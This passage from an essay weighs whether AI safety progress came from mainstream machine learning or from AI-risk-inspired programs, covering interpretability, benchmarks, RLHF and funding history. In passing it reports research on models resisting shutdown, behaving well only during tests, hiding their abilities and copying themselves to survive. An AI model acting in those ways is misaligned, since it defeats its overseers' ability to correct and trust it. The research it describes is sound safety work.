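| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
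| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The helpfulness ratings do not track whether a field came from classical AI-risk writing. Agent foundations, MIRI's specialty, got a 3, while fairness and computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences into one decision, each scored at least 6. Robustness to changing conditions got only a 1. That rating does not cover attacks by an opponent, and evaluation was not on the list, so the table tests only part of the case for the three programs.

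Critch's reasons concern the effects of a method once it exists. Companies can resist a rule more easily if they can say that nobody knows how to comply with it, so Critch thought the most valuable thing a computer scientist could do was show in advance that compliance is possible. Interpretability scored well partly because it could help institutions that rely on AI remain understandable to each other and to regulators. Preference learning, which trains systems on what people say they want, scored badly because Critch expected it mostly to help companies sell products sooner.

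The forecasts for neglect look reasonable so far. Interpretability papers have multiplied since 2020, and training on human preferences has become standard. If Critch was right about 2015, someone who moved into interpretability then had much more leverage than an equally skilled person who did so ten years later. Olah's early work at Google supports this answer only in part, because the timing was right but the AI-risk community had not sent him there.

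In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a broader case for working the way machine-learning researchers do. In their view, the field advances when someone turns a vague goal into a score that a computer can easily calculate, as the organizers of the early speech contests did. A good benchmark can therefore have high leverage, because its creators build the test and other people do most of the work.

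Hendrycks and Woodside also thought that particular techniques seldom last. Deep networks replaced most earlier methods in computer vision after 2012, and large language models later did the same in much of natural-language processing. They found it hard to imagine how anyone concerned about safety in the late 2000s could have invented an algorithm still used in 2022. But that person could have built a dataset or persuaded students to take up the subject, and some of those students would have been professors by 2022.

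Their point about people is plausible, but the claim about techniques goes too far. Gradient attacks on classifiers, the idea of worst-case training, and the mathematics of sparse coding all predate 2014 and survived the change to deep networks. Most of what disappeared was software and hand-designed features. A benchmark can also misdirect thousands of people, as truthfulness scores may have done by tracking general capability. Hendrycks had himself led the creation of MMLU, which attracted enormous effort, nearly all of it aimed at making models more knowledgeable.

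The work of Barnes's small team best supports this second answer. The team used ordinary agent software to test whether a model could copy itself and survive. Without this work, several years might have passed before another group asked that question.

### Ideas about what to look for

A third answer is that the leverage came from concepts. On this view, the classical writers contributed few usable methods but told later researchers which behavior to look for, such as resisting shutdown or behaving well only during tests. Barnes's team could not have asked the question without some idea that a machine might want to copy itself.

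In 2023, many people in the field had given up mathematical safety research for experiments on language models. Its defenders pointed out that many experimental projects investigate problems theorists had identified years earlier, and that Bostrom's ideas had influenced policy discussions at the leading companies. They conceded that these connections were often more conceptual than direct. They also argued that theory might matter more later, because slow progress would give basic research time to produce results, and because methods that control a system about as capable as a person may fail on a far more capable one.

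Leverage also depends on cost, and mathematics is cheap because theorists don't need a computing cluster. The defenders thought that few good theorists would be equally good at experiments, so moving them to experimental work would gain little. They also saw less risk that theory would speed up the development of more powerful AI, though one reader who agreed with most of the argument had kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed useful for that.

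Critch's ratings give this position some support. Agent foundations scored low for direct helpfulness but highest for educational value, because Critch thought it did the best job of questioning hidden assumptions. In one of Critch's examples, AI systems make a decision a million times. If the decisions are independent, one must be about 99.99994% sure of each to be even 55% sure that none goes catastrophically wrong. This calculation needs no theory of agents, but people who test one system at a time might not think to do it.

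Concepts can also mislead. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that the early theoretical work did very little to show how to align powerful AI, and may even have done harm by teaching people to expect machines that rigidly maximize a single goal. The critics who compared research on scheming with studies of ape language similarly worried about researchers finding what they expect. These objections weaken the claim that the concepts did good, but they assume that the concepts had influence.

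It is harder to estimate how long the same ideas would have taken to appear without Bostrom or Omohundro. For research on whether models recognize tests, the delay might have been short, since language models' outputs soon began to mention the tests. Self-preservation is less obvious, and a tester who had never heard of the theory would have had little reason to tell a model it was being replaced and watch what it did. The theory probably brought these experiments forward by more years.

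### More capable models

A fourth answer is that better models turned methods of little practical value into useful ones. Belrose used this argument to oppose a pause in AI development. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical debate and small experiments. Belrose thought they made great progress once they had large language models. The leading example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred.

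Christiano tried the method too early, and his account in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) is good evidence for this. He recalled building a prototype in mid-2017 with an older type of language model, and the results did not look promising enough to expand. OpenAI finished its first project applying the method to language models in 2019. Christiano had also hoped that more elaborate techniques, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, would start to work on fairly small versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

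As a general history, though, Belrose's account leaves out a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples in 2014, and Olah's team was practicing audits on altered image classifiers by 2019. None of those networks was anything like a general intelligence. Money and interest also grew after 2020, so comparing the years before and after GPT-3 can't isolate the model's effect. Capable models were essential for studying some questions, such as whether a model will hide its abilities, but much less important for others.

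It would also be strange for a safety donor to take credit for more capable models. Commercial companies were going to spend billions of dollars building them anyway, and the models create much of the danger that safety research is meant to reduce. If they make every method ten times as useful, a donor should still rank the methods in the same order, but they do affect when to spend. Donors can wait for the right model before funding a method that takes a month to develop, but they have to fund one that needs a decade of mathematics or a generation of trained researchers before anyone can see whether it will work.

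### A method that went the other way

Reinforcement learning from human feedback contrasts with the three programs because people concerned about alignment developed much of it and mainstream companies then adopted it. Its builders had an unusually large direct effect on the products people use. People still dispute whether that effect was good.

Christiano argued that the work was worthwhile because researchers need a basic solution before they can study how it fails. He also thought that companies would have developed the method later, once it mattered commercially. His rough guess was that his work on it and on early language models at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

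A critic replied that human feedback had made ChatGPT possible, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as roughly $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that training on examples of good conversation would have produced a very similar chatbot. The critic then pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently launched without training on human feedback and was hostile to some users, but another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Christiano and the critic agreed about who had built the method but disagreed about how good the next best one would have been (V₀ in the definition of leverage). Belrose counted human feedback among the great successes of alignment research, while Critch had given preference learning 1 out of 10.

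### The programs that never helped

All of these arguments start from programs that people still talk about, which favors the mainstream. Adversarial robustness, interpretability and benchmarks are on the list because they turned out to be useful for safety. A fair estimate also has to include the many programs mainstream researchers started that were not useful for safety.

Suppose that in 2010 there were 200 mainstream research programs, six of which later helped with safety, and 10 programs inspired by AI-risk writing, one of which did. A historian looking back would trace six of the seven useful programs, or 86%, to the mainstream. But a funder picking a program at random in 2010 would have had a 3% chance of finding a useful one in the mainstream and a 10% chance among those inspired by AI-risk writing. Both comparisons are correct, but only the funder's bears on how to spend money.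 The 10% figure also depends on a single program, and would have been zero if that program had failed.

Many mainstream programs did little for safety. Computer-vision researchers spent much of the 1980s treating vision as geometry and applied mathematics, and few of their methods survive in the networks that safety researchers study. Most language-processing techniques from before 2018 are now obsolete. Saliency maps attracted many researchers before others showed that some were unreliable. These programs had their own purposes, so it would be unfair to call them failures. But anyone who argues that safety donors should have funded ordinary machine learning in 2010 has to explain how the donors would have avoided programs like these.

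People usually judge MIRI by nearly everything it published rather than only by its successes, and its critics observe that developers use almost none of that work. Machine learning's record would also look much worse if they judged it by every paper at its 2010 conferences. If they judged the AI-risk community only by its successes, they would discuss tests for self-copying and perhaps human feedback.

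Historians of technology have also had trouble working out which research deserves credit for an innovation. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, which started with successful weapons and traced the research behind them back about 20 years. It gave basic science little of the credit. Critics said the period was too short, and TRACES, a study commissioned by the National Science Foundation, looked further back and found basic science much more important. Both studies started with innovations that had worked, so neither could show how much basic or applied research had led to no successful innovation.

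RAND's *New Report Helps Inform Decisions about How Science Should Be Funded* (2011) describes Project Retrosight, a study that worked forward from 29 grants for research on heart disease and stroke, awarded 15 to 20 years earlier. The researchers found that clinical research had done more for society over that period, while basic research had had more influence on other academics. They selected the 29 cases carefully, so the results may not represent all such grants, but the design could include grants that achieved nothing.

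A similar study of AI safety would be feasible. It could take a random sample of papers from a 2010 machine-learning conference, along with everything MIRI published in the same period, and measure how much safety researchers later used each group. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants would be another good starting point, because many went to academics outside the AI-risk community. Tracking the results of these grants would give success rates for different kinds of research. Estimating what the recipients would have done without the money would also require tracking applicants who narrowly missed getting a grant.
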